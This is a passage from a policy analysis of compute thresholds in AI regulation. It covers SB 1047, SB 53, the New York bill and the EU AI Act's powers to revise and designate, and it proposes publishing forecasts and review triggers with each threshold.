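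A threshold that combines compute and cost can also drift, as SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, shows. As introduced, the bill relied on 10^26 operations alone. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the version that passed also required the compute to cost more than $100 million. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition would already have determined the cut-off. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cut-off would have reached 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2. It would have risen while better methods were lowering the compute needed for any given capability.

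A rebuttable presumption applies duties to models that meet a simple criterion, unless the developer shows that its model shouldn't be covered. This reduces the burden of over-coverage, which justifies a lower threshold. If rebuttals halve c_o in the first example, the best threshold falls from 10^25.4 to 10^25.2.

### Powers to revise the thresholds

Thresholds need a built-in way to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says it should allow for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. EU law comes closest to this. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission amends the compute threshold and adds benchmarks or other indicators through delegated acts. These take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either can extend by another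 three. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of about three over the full six months, so the Commission should base a new threshold on a forecast for the date it takes effect.

The European Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold. *Annex XIII* lists what it has to consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or its estimated cost, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. For models behind AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. That makes designation suitable for models whose capabilities come from inference compute or a good scaffold, which the 10^25 threshold doesn't count. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

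The Commission appears to have used neither power by December 2026, though it has considered changing the compute threshold for well over a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which suggests that the Commission was readier to reconsider the threshold than to develop alternatives to it.

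By April there was still no commitment to an update. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amending law that took effect in July mainly gave organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems and didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission did not appoint the AI Act's scientific panel until June 2026. The panel's experts can alert the Commission to systemic risks, which could prompt a designation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as the subjects the panel discussed that November, but not the compute threshold. The panel had also helped to write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Those companies' models were mostly far above any plausible threshold, so the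 incidents gave the Commission little reason to hurry the review.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour thresholds based on compute and revenue over those based on capability tests. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them, which could easily take another year.

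The New York bill that passed in 2025 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, a rare attempt to deal with copies that need little compute. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and Illinois lawmakers took up a similar approach in SB 315. Matching definitions make compliance easier for companies, but one wrong forecast then affects several states, and each may wait for the others before changing its threshold.

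### Who wants the EU threshold changed

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported. That reason doesn't depend on whether compute predicts danger. In its position paper, industry asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before the duties began in August 2025, because 10^25 covered less capable models than legislators had intended. 10^25 indeed no longer marked the frontier, but a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only about one to four known models at the end of 2025, and possibly not GPT-5, one of the best models of that year. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have covered between 4 and 11 of the models that companies released or announced in the first seven months of 2025, which is closer to the group legislators described.

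The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest the presumption, so these experts presumably want a clearer or easier procedure. If revising the threshold means raising it, easier rebuttal would weaken the case for doing so.

Calls for a lower threshold are less common. *The Closing Window* makes the strongest case, arguing that the threshold should be lowered as methods improve. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety, which also support a lower threshold, but they don't propose a number for the EU.

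Much of the dispute over whether to raise or lower the threshold comes from ambiguity about which models it should cover. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is a relative standard, so as the best models improve, an older model can drop out of the group without becoming any less dangerous. Erben and colleagues' aim of covering 10 to 20 models fits this standard and implies a higher threshold, since Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Covering every model able to help with a serious cyberattack is an absolute standard and requires the threshold to fall, so no single compute threshold can meet both standards for long.

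Others want to replace or supplement the fixed threshold. Cohere suggests a dynamic threshold or other ways of choosing models for scrutiny, partly because developers might game a fixed one. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update their first filter and add other metrics as the technology and market change.

The industry paper would let a provider choose a capability test instead of the compute threshold, though it acknowledges that benchmarks become outdated too quickly to offer legal certainty on their own. Because the test would be optional, a provider would use it only if it led to an exemption. A model would therefore carry the duties only when both criteria flagged it, which raises the share of missed models from 10% to 19% in the earlier example.

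The paper makes a better point about small changes near the threshold. If the law adds the compute used for a modification to that of the original model, a minor safety update could push a model from just below 10^25 FLOP to just above it, so a company might skip the update. Raising the threshold would only move this problem to other models. Ignoring modifications below a certain size would fix it more directly, though the law would have to count a series of small modifications together.

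Changing the threshold also does little if companies report their compute wrongly. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil-society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would help wherever the threshold is set, and it would produce the data needed to test the next threshold.

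### Publishing a forecast with the threshold

Recital 111 of the AI Act says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Nobody can judge whether the 10^25 threshold meets that standard without knowing what legislators expected it to predict. A regulator could solve this by publishing a short forecast with each new threshold. The table gives an invented example for a regulator with an absolute target.

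| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cover every model that matches a named reference model on a fixed set of tests |
| Forecast | On 31 December 2027, the least compute that achieves this will be 10^25 FLOP |
| 80% interval | 10^24.4 to 10^25.6 FLOP |
| Judgement about costs | Missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as covering a harmless one |
| Resulting threshold | 10^24.4 FLOP |
| Expected workload | 60 new notifications in 2027, with an 80% interval of 40 to 90 |
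| Scoring date | 31 January 2028, using archived versions of the tests |
| Trigger for an early review | At least 3 of 20 sampled models below the threshold match the reference model, or notifications exceed 90 |

If setting the threshold too high is judged nine times as bad as setting it too low, the threshold is the lower end of the 80% interval. Anyone who dislikes the result can say whether they dispute the forecast, its uncertainty or the nine-to-one ratio. A company could argue that the forecast of 10^25 is too low, and a civil-society group could argue for a ratio of 20 to 1, without either having to present the disagreement as purely technical.

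The sampling trigger is meant to detect capable models below the threshold, which would normally go unnoticed. Suppose the regulator accepts that 5% of models below the threshold match the reference, tests a random 20 of them every six months, and starts a review if three or more match. If the true share is still 5%, about 7.5% of rounds will trigger a review by chance, or roughly one every seven years. If the share has risen to 25%, a round will trigger a review 91% of the time. Open-weight models are the easiest to sample because the regulator doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but a sample limited to them could miss a change among closed models.

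The workload trigger is meant for the opposite problem, when the regulator receives more notifications than its staff can examine. Article 52 of the Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so the public could check part of this forecast. The least compute used to match the reference model would be harder to check, but the regulator could publish a rounded figure without naming the developer.

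A trigger should start a review of the threshold rather than change it automatically. An unusual model or a faulty benchmark could activate the trigger, and companies need some notice before their duties change. Bertuzzi describes the European debate as a test of how rules can be both adaptable and legally predictable. Publishing the trigger helps with both, because it commits the regulator to considering a revision and lets companies anticipate one.

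The regulator should hold a scheduled review even if neither trigger goes off, since both depend on tests that can become outdated. At that review it would score the old forecast and publish how far off it was before issuing a new one. If the least compute turned out to be 10^24 FLOP, the outcome would be below the 80% interval. A single miss is unremarkable, because one outcome in five should fall outside such an interval. After two or three misses in the same direction, the regulator should widen the next interval and move its centre, or change to a design that doesn't need this forecast.
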